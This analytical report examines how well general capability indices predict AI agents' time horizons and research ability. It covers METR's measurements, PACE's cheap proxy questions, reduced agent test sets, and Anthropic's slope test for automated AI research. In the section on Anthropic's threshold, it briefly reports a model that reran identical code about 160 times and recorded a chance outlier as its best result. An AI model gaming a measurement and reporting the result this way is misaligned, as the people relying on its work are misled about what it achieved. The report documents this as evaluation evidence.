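METR first needs to know how long each task takes a human. It pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports about four attempts per task. For 29% of tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead.

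An AI agent then attempts every task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks per model. METR fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, α is the agent's strength, and β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = α/β. With invented values of α = 4 and β = 0.5, log₂(t) is 8 and the 50% horizon is 2⁸ = 256 minutes, a little over four hours. At an 80% chance the left side is ln(4) = 1.39, and the horizon is only about 37 minutes. The gap between the two horizons can be larger for real models. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon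 at 14.5 hours for a 50% chance of success and about one hour for an 80% chance.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works on them, which is usually several times shorter. A 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and the agent's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

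### How much of the test is research

METR's January 2026 suite has 228 tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, they come from three sources: RE-Bench, which covers machine learning research engineering; HCAST, a broader set of software tasks that includes some machine learning; and SWAA, a set of small computer tasks. METR (2026) took all 73 tasks that it added in January from HCAST. RE-Bench has only seven tasks, so at most seven of the 228 tasks, or about 3%, come from a dedicated research test.

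RE-Bench matters more for strong models, because only 31 tasks take people eight hours or more, and up to seven come from RE-Bench. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, counts every RE-Bench task as eight hours long and uses the human results to set a pass mark. This discards much of the detail in RE-Bench scores, since an agent that barely passes gets the same credit as one that far exceeds the human result.

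### The fitted formula

Ho and colleagues looked for a link between their ability score and METR's horizons. They randomly chose about 60% of the models that had both, fitted a straight line from ability to the logarithm of the horizon, and checked it on the other 40%. The result was

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58),

where C is ability on their original scale, before Epoch AI rescaled it to make the ECI. GPT-5 has a C of 2.65, so its predicted horizon is exp(9.78 − 4.58) = exp(5.20) = 181 minutes, or about three hours. METR had measured 138 minutes, with a 95% interval from 68 to 281. In January 2026, METR re-estimated GPT-5 on the enlarged suite and got 214 minutes. The formula is therefore 31% too high or 15% too low, and METR's change of tasks moved the target further than either error.

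The same calculation for other models gives these results:

| Model | C | Formula (minutes) | METR, original suite | METR, enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 | 56 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 | 86 | 101 |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | 108 | 109 | None |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 | 138 | 214 |

Some of the models were probably used to fit the line, so these are not independent tests. The formula does well for time horizons from minutes to hours, but it underestimates those of both Claude models on the original suite, by factors of 1.5 and 2.0. This fits the earlier finding that Claude models are better at software than their general scores suggest.

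Ho and colleagues report an R² of 0.85 for the fit. A reader's notes on the paper give the test R² as 0.753, perhaps from another version. The difference hardly matters, because about 26 models had both scores and only ten or so were held out for the test, so another random draw could easily change R² by 0.1. Holding out random models is also an easier test than holding out the newest ones, since most of the random models fall between models used to fit the line.

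Ho and colleagues then tried single benchmarks in place of the combined score:

| Predictor | R² for the logarithm of the horizon |
|---|---|
| Combined ability score | 0.85 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.75 |
| FrontierMath | 0.97 |
| Median of 18 benchmarks | 0.62 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Negative |

FrontierMath's R² of 0.97 is based on about ten models, and a very high R² is easy to get with so few points. Six benchmarks beat the combined score, but none had more than 13 models in common with METR's data. Another 20 benchmarks had fewer than five models in common, too few to analyse.

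The negative R² for SWE-bench Verified means that it predicts time horizons worse than guessing the average would. This is odd, because fixing software bugs is closer to METR's tasks than answering chemistry questions is. One possible reason is that few older models have SWE-bench scores, so the scores cover a narrow range of ability. A wider range probably raises GPQA Diamond's R², so its higher value does not show that scientific knowledge matters more for software work.

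Because the formula is exponential, small errors in ability become large errors in the horizon. A gain of ln(2)/3.69 = 0.19 in C doubles the predicted horizon. When Ho and colleagues wrote the paper, the ten best models' abilities were within about 0.2 of one another, so their predicted horizons differed by at most a factor of about two, which is no larger than the formula's error for Claude Opus 4.

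### Predictions made in advance

In December 2025, Epoch AI used the ECI to predict time horizons for three new models. The news site Aigazine reports the predictions and an R² of 0.92 for the underlying fit. METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 the same month and its estimates for the other two in February 2026.

| Model | Epoch AI's prediction | METR's first estimate | METR's estimate ÷ prediction |
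|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.9 hours | About 4 hours | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 hours | About 6.6 hours | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.6 hours | 4.8 hours | 1.9 |

All three predictions were within a factor of two, which is respectable given that time horizons had risen from minutes to hours in under three years. But the predicted order did not match METR's results. Epoch AI's method ranked Gemini 3 Pro first, while METR's results ranked it last, and the rank correlation was −0.5. METR's intervals are wide enough that the true order could differ from the measured one. For Opus 4.5, the estimate on the enlarged suite is 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729.

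Epoch AI's underestimate for Opus 4.5 was partly foreseeable. METR's figures for the two earlier Claude models were 1.5 and 2.0 times what the Rosetta Stone formula gives, a geometric mean of about 1.7. Multiplying Epoch AI's prediction of 2.6 hours by 1.7 gives 4.4 hours, close to the measured 4.8. Two models are little evidence for a correction, but anyone who uses a general score to predict horizons should at least check how the predictions did for earlier models from the same developer.

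The predictions for Anthropic's next models are harder to score. They come from *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, in which a statistical consultant who has worked with METR and Epoch AI used ability values read off a chart of Anthropic's own version of the index. The fit had an R² above 0.99 and predicted time horizons of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

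METR's page lists Opus 4.7 among the models without a horizon. METR added an early version of Mythos Preview on May 8, 2026, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its task suite. The consultant had expected this problem because the longest task takes 30 hours and very few take more than 16. So the post also predicts 80% horizons, which are short enough for METR's tasks to measure: 2.6 hours for Opus 4.7 and 5.5 hours for Mythos Preview.

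*How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) fitted ability scores to the time horizons of 14 reasoning models, with an R² of 0.977, and predicted a horizon of 16 hours for Mythos. The consultant's forecast is two and a half times as long. Both lines fit the known models closely but differ this much for Mythos, so a high R² does not guarantee an accurate forecast beyond the models used in the fit. METR's suite could not reliably determine which forecast was right.

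Longer tasks now allow a rough check at the top of the scale. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), came with an enlarged task set. GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

GPT-6 Astra's ECI is 166, which is 16 points above GPT-5's. At Epoch AI's rough rate of five points per doubling of the time horizon, 16 points is 3.2 doublings, or a factor of 9.2. Multiplying GPT-5's 214 minutes by 9.2 gives about 33 hours. This is close to a 40-hour week, but "about a work week" is a loose target, and an ECI three points higher would have given 50 hours. The comparison is also partly circular, because METR's horizons are among the inputs to the current ECI.

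### Release date predicts horizons too

Ability scores and horizons both rise over time, so release date may explain much of this fit too. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) cites METR's fit of the logarithm of the horizon to release date alone, which has an R² of 0.98 across 15 frontier models. The fits to ability scores have lower R² values, 0.85 and 0.92. The comparison is not quite fair, because METR's fit covers only models that were at the frontier when they came out. A weak new model would have a much shorter horizon than its release date suggests, and an ability score should help most with such models.

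To be useful for frontier models, the score has to predict differences in time horizon between models released at about the same time. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 came out within about a month of each other, and the ECI put their time horizons in the wrong order. Three models are too few to settle the question, but they are a more relevant test than an R² calculated on a set that includes much older models such as GPT-4.

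Changes in the pace of progress give the link more support. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024 and that growth in METR's horizons sped up by 40% that October. Two unrelated series could both drift upwards, but they would be less likely to speed up in the same year. The two speeds also agree. Since September 2024 the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. At five points per doubling, horizons should double every 4.3 months. METR measured a doubling time of 131 days, also 4.3 months, for models released since 2023. (For models since 2024 it was only 89 days, so the match depends on the period.)

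The conversion therefore seems more useful for estimating when frontier models will reach a given time horizon than for predicting which of two new models will have the longer one.

### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

METR's measurements are least certain for the strongest models. The January suite has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and used estimates for the rest. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the older suite had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the models of late 2025. One or two extra successes could lengthen a horizon considerably, and a developer could get them by training on similar tasks. Some of the gap between a predicted and a measured horizon may come from luck or targeted training.

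Errors in the human completion times would affect every model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons under different assumptions. Accounting for failed human attempts lengthened them by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which is another reason to trust a converted growth rate more than a converted number of hours.

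Nguyen and Fithian question whether difficulty rises in a straight line with log₂(t). They replaced that term in METR's formula with a flexible curve and fitted it to 26 AI systems' results on the 228 tasks. They found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. Lengthening a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

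A conversion that assumes every doubling of the time horizon takes the same gain in ability will be wrong at some horizons. If horizons grew quickly where doublings were easier, a line fitted partly to models in that range could be too steep and overestimate later horizons. But Epoch AI's predictions were too low for two of the three December models, so other errors must have been larger.

The line is especially uncertain at lengths that METR has never tested. Ho and colleagues extended the trend in ability to October 2028 and converted the result into a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The longest task in METR's January 2026 suite takes 30 hours. A 17-week project may well require abilities that no 30-hour task requires, such as recovering from a bad plan made a month earlier.

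### Long horizons and weak research judgment

A horizon is an average over software tasks, so it can hide a weakness at research. Suppose an agent solves 90% of the long tasks from outside RE-Bench but none of the seven from RE-Bench. It would still solve about 22 of the 31 long tasks, or 70%, and METR's curve would probably put its 50% horizon above eight hours. Someone could predict that horizon correctly from the agent's high ECI and still be wrong about whether the agent can do research.

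The level of a horizon also depends heavily on the tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* calculates horizons from a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems and gets 14.5 hours for GPT-5, about four times METR's 214 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6 it gets 37.7 hours, compared with METR's roughly 12 hours in spring 2026. Both sources rank GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 in the same order. Horizons on WeirdML double about every five months. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other areas, such as self-driving and operating a computer, but at different levels. A formula fitted to METR's software tasks therefore needs a new fit to give the right number of hours for another kind of work.

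METR's tasks are also tidier than most research, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. The November 2026 update added tasks that require more judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The same update put time horizons on checkable tasks at about a work week. Designing an evaluation is an ordinary part of AI research, so the failure there is direct evidence that a model with a week-long software horizon cannot necessarily do a week of research.

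Figures from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from the ECI with those that OpenAI and Google report for their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the ECI-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. At a ratio of 33, a predicted horizon of 5.5 hours would correspond to ten minutes of real work. The ratios probably have several causes, because the companies' tasks are messier than METR's and the companies may judge success and human time differently. Even so, the ratios are far larger than the errors of about a factor of two in the December predictions, which covered only METR's own tasks.

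## Selecting cheap questions that stand in for an agent test

Every prediction so far has used whole-benchmark scores or an index built from them. But some questions in a benchmark may predict agent performance much better than others. In PACE, Song and colleagues therefore search tens of thousands of cheap questions for 100 that together best predict a model's score on an expensive agent test.

### How PACE chooses its questions

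PACE starts from a table with a row for each of 14 models and a column for each of 44,238 candidate questions. The questions come from 19 general benchmarks, including MMLU, GPQA and others that test planning, following instructions, reading code and interpreting pictures. Each model also has a score on the agent test to be predicted, and every model took that test in the same scaffold, OpenHands.

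PACE picks questions in two ways. One uses a local criterion, which is the rank correlation between the models' results on a question and their scores on the agent test. PACE ignores the correlation's sign, so a question that the better agents tend to get wrong counts as much as one that they tend to get right.

The global criterion also considers how much a question contributes to the general pattern of results. A singular value decomposition, the calculation behind principal components, finds the main ways in which the models' results differ and gives each question a weight on each of them. The sum of a question's squared weights is its leverage. PACE ranks questions by

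leverage × |rank correlation with the agent test|.

Suppose one question has a leverage of 0.0005 and a correlation of 0.7, and another has a leverage of 0.0003 and a correlation of 0.9. The products are 0.00035 and 0.00027, so the first question ranks higher under the global criterion and the second ranks higher under the local criterion.

Each criterion selects part of the set of 100 questions. PACE then fits a regression to each part and takes a weighted average of the two predicted agent scores. To predict which of two models is the better agent, it fits a similar rule to the differences between their answers.

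The agent scores are noisy, since a different set of tasks would have given somewhat different results. To account for this, Song and colleagues resample the tasks 300 times. For a test with 500 tasks, they draw 500 at random each time, with repeats allowed, and recalculate every model's score. They then fit the regression to all 300 versions at once. Without this step, the average error rose from 3.8 to 4.6 points and the rank correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.66.

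Resampling may improve score predictions so much because having 300 times as much data makes any fixed penalty on large weights count for less. Without such a penalty, resampling should change little, since a least-squares fit to 300 noisy copies of a score gives the same result as a fit to their average, which is almost exactly the original score. Resampling has a clearer benefit for comparing pairs of models. If two models are nearly tied, their order flips from round to round, so the pair has less influence on the rule.

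### Results

Song and colleagues left out each of the 14 models in turn and predicted its scores from the other 13.

| Agent test | What the agent does | Average miss (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs ordered correctly | Largest sources of the 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Answers questions using the web and other tools | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% | PlanBench (37), IFEval (26) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes software bugs | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% | VisualWebBench (34), VisualPuzzles (29) |
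| SWE-bench Multimodal | Fixes bugs reported with images | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% | PlanBench (22), RepoBench (20) |
| SWT-bench | Writes tests that expose bugs | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% | PlanBench (56), VisualWebBench (34) |
| Average | | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% | |

At the prices listed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 100 questions that stand in for SWT-bench cost less than a dollar to run, while the full test costs about $420.

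The paper's results for Lasso, a standard regression method that drops unhelpful questions, provide a rough baseline for judging PACE's accuracy. At the strongest setting tested, Lasso's predictions had a rank correlation of zero with the real scores, which suggests that it had dropped every question and was predicting the other models' average score. Its average error was 7.5 points, so PACE roughly halves the error of a guess.

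Some of PACE's choices are odd. SWE-bench Verified involves only text and code, but 65 of the 100 questions PACE chose to stand in for it include pictures. For SWT-bench, PACE chose 56 planning questions, 44 picture questions and none about code. Song and colleagues explain that the visual questions can separate the 14 models, but the basic coding questions can't because most of the models already handle them.

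Several of the 14 models, such as DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder, accept only text. A picture question may therefore predict agent scores mostly by separating these models from those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which accept images and also happen to be better agents. The question would stop predicting agent scores once a text-only model matched them as an agent.

The number of questions has little effect on PACE's accuracy. With 25 questions, its predictions were off by an average of 4.0 points, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The lowest average error was 3.3 points, with 400 questions. If 25 questions do about as well as 100, the questions are probably measuring each model's general ability and little that is specific to agents.

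In that case, a plain average over whole benchmarks might do as well. Song and colleagues compare PACE with two regression methods and with random samples of the agent tasks, but not with a plain benchmark average. A rough calculation for this report uses thirteen models released between September 2025 and May 2026 that have both an ECI score and an average over five agent tests on the leaderboard that supplied PACE's target scores. The rank correlation between ECI and the agent average is 0.88. When each model is left out in turn and a straight line is fitted to the rest, the line's prediction of the omitted model's agent average is off by 3.3 points on average.

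This comparison favours the ECI somewhat, because an average of five tests is less noisy than one test and SWE-bench Verified is among the ECI's inputs. Only five of the 13 models are in PACE's sample. Even so, there is no good evidence yet that choosing individual questions beats using a general index. PACE's clear advantage is that it needs only 100 answers from a new model, while an index needs results from several complete benchmarks.

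### Too many questions and too few models

With 44,238 questions and 13 models, some questions will match the agent ranking by luck. Suppose six of the 13 models answer a question correctly, and chance determines which six. There are 1,716 ways to choose six models from 13. One consists of the six best agents and another of the six worst, which PACE counts as equally good, so the chance of a perfect match is 2 in 1,716. If all 44,238 questions were like this, about 52 would match perfectly, enough to fill half the budget. The real number is probably lower, because many questions are too easy or too hard to split the models so evenly.

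The researchers repeated the question selection in every round without the left-out model. If they had chosen the questions once, using all 14 models, and left models out only for the regression, questions that matched the agent scores by chance would have made the reported error far too low. Lasso's average error was 0.5 points on the models used for fitting and 5.7 on left-out models, which shows how much this matters. PACE's average error rose only from 2.9 to 3.8.

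There may also be a smaller leak. "Held-out validation" was used to choose how to split the budget between the two criteria and how to weight the two predictions. If the same left-out models were used to make these choices and to measure the final error, the reported error is slightly too low.

Leaving out one model at a time is also an easy test, because 11 of the 14 models have at least one relative from the same developer in the sample. When PACE predicts Claude Opus 4.6's score, for instance, Claude Opus 4.5 is one of the calibration models (those used to choose and weight the questions). All 14 models came out between mid-2025 and February 2026, and the paper doesn't test later ones. Song and colleagues expect the error to grow for models with a new architecture or training method, and recommend updating the calibration models from time to time.

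Work on shortening ordinary benchmarks suggests that choosing questions with weaker models is a serious problem when predicting the scores of stronger ones. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, predict a model's score on a whole benchmark from 5 to 15% of its questions. Their method usually predicts more accurately than other methods when the new models resemble those used to choose the questions. But it tends to underestimate the scores of the best models, and they advise against using it on models much better than those used to choose the questions. When they chose questions with weaker models and tested on the top 30%, the most accurate method was a different one, which starts from a random sample of questions and then corrects the result.

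Calibrating on more models would reduce the effect of luck, but wouldn't necessarily make predictions more accurate for new kinds of model. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) tested 65 models on 109,564 questions. It estimated several abilities for each model and the demands of each question, then chose each new question based on the model's earlier answers. After 16 questions, its predictions of scores on 112 other sets of questions were off by less than 7 points on average. Taking the length of questions and answers into account cut the tokens needed for this accuracy from 141,000 to 22,000. However, the study didn't test agents, and its main analysis excluded reasoning models. Getting 65 models' scores on a research test would also be far more expensive.

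None of the four agent tests that PACE targets is a research test. Three involve software bugs and the fourth involves looking things up. A selection method can't find questions that test a skill the target needs if the pool has none. One way to fill such a gap is to turn recorded agent work into questions, as APTBench does.

### Running fewer agent tasks

Another way to save money is to run less of the agent test. This costs more than PACE but measures the right kind of work. Full runs have become expensive. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026, one pass over SWE-bench Verified cost between $715 and $935 for three frontier models.

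*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes running only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. If a share p of agents solves a task, the information it gives about an agent's ability is proportional to p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 for a task that half of them solve and 0.09 for one that a tenth solve. Tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails cost just as much to run but hardly help to rank agents.

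He tested the rule on results from eight agent benchmarks, always choosing the tasks without using results from the agents whose scores he wanted to predict. It worked on seven and cut the number of tasks by 44 to 70%. On the hardest level of CORE-Bench, the replication test and the most relevant of the eight, the rule kept 15 of 45 tasks and saved about $44 of the $66 that a typical run costs.

| Agents to be predicted | Rank correlation, CORE-Bench | Rank correlation, average of all benchmarks with results |
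|---|---|---|
| One agent left out | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| All agents with a new scaffold | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Agents submitted later | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Random sets of CORE-Bench tasks averaged only 0.78, and the worst did no better than 0.59.

These correlations are not comparable with PACE's 0.81, although they are much higher. The 15 tasks are part of the 45-task score they predict, which guarantees some agreement, whereas PACE's questions don't overlap with its targets.

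Predicting scores is harder than predicting ranks here too. With the best selection method for each benchmark, R² for scores was 0.90 when one agent was left out, 0.71 for later agents and 0.65 for new scaffolds. Ndzomga therefore recommends reporting only rankings from the shorter test. His rule needs about five to ten complete runs to start and closer to 15 to be stable. He would choose new tasks if an occasional full run showed that the rank correlation had fallen below 0.75.

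The rule failed on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, because only four of its 65 tasks were in the middle range. It also applies only to tasks that an agent passes or fails. RE-Bench and PostTrainBench give continuous scores, and they have only seven and 28 tasks respectively, so there are few to remove.

### Predicting single tasks

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predict whether an agent will succeed at a particular task. They separate the model from its scaffold:

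chance of success = σ(model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty),

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI formula. With invented values of 1.0 for the model, 0.5 for the scaffold and 1.2 for the task, the chance is σ(0.3) = 57%. A weaker scaffold with a value of −0.5 lowers it to σ(−0.7) = 33%.

The formula can predict how an untested combination of model and scaffold will perform, provided that both appear elsewhere in the data. The researchers measured accuracy by how often a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. For new combinations on SWE-bench Verified, the figure was 93%, compared with 85% for a rule that used only each task's average success rate. It was 70% when they held out a whole benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and estimated its tasks' difficulty from their descriptions, solutions and tests. The method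 can't make predictions for a completely new model or scaffold, although evaluators usually want to know about a new model.

The formula also assumes that a better scaffold helps every model, but in the PaperBench results given earlier, the second scaffold helped o1 and hurt Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ge and colleagues warn that the assumption may fail more often as developers train models together with their own scaffolds.

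Their method is more promising as a way to start a short test. The program uses the predicted ability of a new combination as a first guess, then picks whichever task would be most informative. The first guess alone was as accurate as an estimate from about ten randomly chosen tasks. The advantage was gone after about 40 tasks. Skipping ten tasks saves a lot of time on a research test, where each may take ten hours, but the method needs every earlier agent's result on every task. Ge and colleagues note that these data are not public for many major agent tests, including MLE-bench, PaperBench and RE-Bench.

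An evaluator can also stop runs early. Shi and colleagues trained a program on other agents' runs to recognise when success or failure was almost certain. On three agent tests, it saved 13 to 26% of the steps and barely changed the rankings, with rank correlations of at least 0.96. Stopping early could be risky on research tasks. In the PostTrainBench run described earlier, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 seemed likely to fail at the halfway point but recovered before time ran out.

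### A design for a research-test proxy

Nobody seems to have built a set of cheap questions to predict scores on a machine learning research test. PostTrainBench would be a reasonable test to predict, because its scores are public and well below the maximum, and the amount of noise in them is known.

Twenty calibration models would be a sensible minimum. If ten of the 20 answer a question correctly, the chance that it perfectly matches the agent test by luck is 2 in 184,756. Among 44,238 such questions, the expected number of lucky perfect matches falls from about 52 to 0.5, though near matches would still be common. The models should range from weak to strong, with at most two from any family, and all should run in the same scaffold. Three runs of 28 tasks at ten hours each take 840 hours per model, which costs about $2,500 at $3 an hour. Twenty models would cost about $50,000, plus the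 agents' tokens.

The candidate questions should exclude those with pictures and those that nearly all or nearly none of the models get right. Selection should also drop PACE's sign rule, because when the models that are better at research get a question wrong, the pattern is more likely to reflect luck than insight. Running 400 questions would cost only a few dollars per model. With so few calibration models, a simple selection method is safer than an elaborate one. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) describes shortening benchmarks by choosing the best of many random subsets, a method that had its greatest advantage when only about five models were available. The pool should also include some questions made from recorded research runs, such as whether a given training job will finish before the deadline.

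The designers should publish the questions' weights, keep the questions private so that developers can't train on them, and then wait for at least eight new models to test the predictions on, including some from developers outside the calibration set. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that their own predictions were unreliable for models unlike any others in their data, so the designers should report results for such models separately.

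**When to give up.** The noise estimates given earlier for PostTrainBench allow a rough scale for the average miss, measured against three-run averages:

| Average miss | Equivalent to |
|---|---|
| 1.2 points | A perfect prediction, because the three-run averages are themselves noisy |
| 2.3 points | One complete run of the test, which costs about $840 in computing time |
| 2.5 points | The straight line from ECI |
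| 2.9 points | Assuming no progress beyond the best of the weaker models |

A proxy that misses by more than 2.5 points is not worth building, because the ECI already does as well for free. For ranking, the proxy should put at least 86% of pairs in the right order, as the ECI did. A proxy can reduce the ECI's error by only about 1.3 points, and eight later models could hardly confirm that improvement, because an average over eight models is uncertain by about 0.7 points with errors of this size. The designers should therefore use the proxy and the ECI to predict the same new models and compare the results model by model.

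## Using a general index to judge whether AI is automating AI research

Several AI companies have promised to watch for the point when AI can do AI research by itself and so speed up the development of later models. The strongest models now pass many research tests, so Anthropic has added a general index to the evidence it uses to judge whether AI has reached that point.

A company can take a high score on such an index as a sign that a model can do research, which is the inference examined so far. It can also take a faster rise in scores as a sign that AI is already speeding up the company's research.

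How fast index scores rise does not by itself show whether AI is automating AI research. If scores start rising twice as fast, AI may be the cause, but so may extra computing power, new staff or a good idea from a human researcher. AI could also be doing much of the research while scores rise no faster than before, because the research may have become harder.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, contains a threshold for automated research. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

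The doubling refers to the pace of progress, not output per person. Doubling the number of researchers would not double that pace, because each extra researcher adds less than the one before and they all need computing power to test their ideas.

The index serves as a first check. Anthropic reasons that if general capabilities are not improving faster than before, AI is probably not speeding up progress. If they are improving faster, the company has to investigate why.

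### The slope test

Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the AECI, uses Epoch AI's method but adds many private benchmarks. In April 2026, it covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. Because the benchmarks differ, AECI and ECI scores are not comparable.

The test for a change of pace has four steps:

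1. Take each Claude model's best AECI score across all its reasoning settings.
2. Keep only the models that set a new company record.
3. Choose one of the three models before the newest as a breakpoint, and fit one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it.
4. Divide the later slope by the earlier one.

For Mythos Preview, the slope ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the score rose by 15.5 points a year before the break and 28.8 after it, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, the score rose by 15.7 points a year before the break and 67.4 after it, a ratio of 4.3.

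The higher figure depends almost entirely on one model and its release date. Mythos Preview came out two months after Opus 4.6. A gain of 10 points in two months is a pace of 60 points a year, but if Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, the pace would have been 30. Anthropic had been using an early version internally since February 24, six weeks before the announcement, and measuring from that date would make the slope much steeper.

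Anthropic checked the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend at release. The upward bend remained, but its size varied a lot. Few of the benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview well, so its score was especially uncertain.

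### Why Anthropic credited human researchers

Taken at face value, a slope ratio of 1.86 is close to the doubling in the policy, and 4.3 is far above it. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that AI had not caused the bend.

In interviews, the people who made the advances confirmed that the AI models of the time had not significantly helped them. This is Anthropic's most direct evidence and also the hardest to check, because the company keeps the details of the research secret, although it gave external reviewers more information.

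Anthropic also pointed out that any AI help in building Mythos Preview came from earlier, weaker models, so even a speed-up caused by AI would not show what Mythos Preview itself can do. This is true, but for the same reason, a normal slope could not have shown that Mythos Preview is unable to speed up AI research.

The third argument concerns productivity. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would raise the pace of progress by a factor of less than two, and that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. A simple formula for the relationship is

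speed-up in progress = (productivity gain)^e,

where e says how strongly progress depends on researchers' output. If a gain of 40 is needed to double progress, e is about 0.19, and a gain of 4 speeds up progress by only about 30%. If e were 0.5, a gain of 4 would be enough to double it. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on e, and nobody has measured it well. The survey answers may also be wrong. METR later suspected that the staff had overestimated their gains.

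Finally, employees had made several early claims that Mythos Preview had produced a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up on these claims and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had first seemed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges some selection bias because it followed up only on the positive claims.

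Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold mainly because its staff had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to replacing them. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold.

In one example of this weakness, the model optimised a program for speed and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated identical code to try to get a faster measurement by chance. It then recorded an outlier as a new best result. A model can do this even if it can explain what measurement noise is.

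A direct test suggested a large improvement. External testers gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five main insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement those four. But the problem was well defined and gave fast feedback, unlike much real research.

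### Later models and the trend

Anthropic fitted a line to its record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and the line rises 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out nine days later, was back to about 1.0 point above it.

This is only weak evidence that Mythos Preview was not speeding up research. Anthropic's staff had used it for about seven weeks when Opus 4.7 came out, which left little time for any help to affect the new model. Opus 4.7 also did not set a record, so it had no effect on the slope ratio.

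The next record came in June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers two versions of one model, of which Fable has more safeguards. Mythos 5 was about as far above the old trend as Mythos Preview had been. If Mythos Preview had started a self-reinforcing speed-up, Mythos 5 should have been even further above the trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports the same pattern in September and concludes that Mythos Preview was probably a one-time jump.

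| Model | Date (2026) | AECI when the card came out | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | 158.91 (as given in June) | 156.19 to 162.84 |
| Mythos 5 | June | 161.29 | 157.32 to 165.39 |
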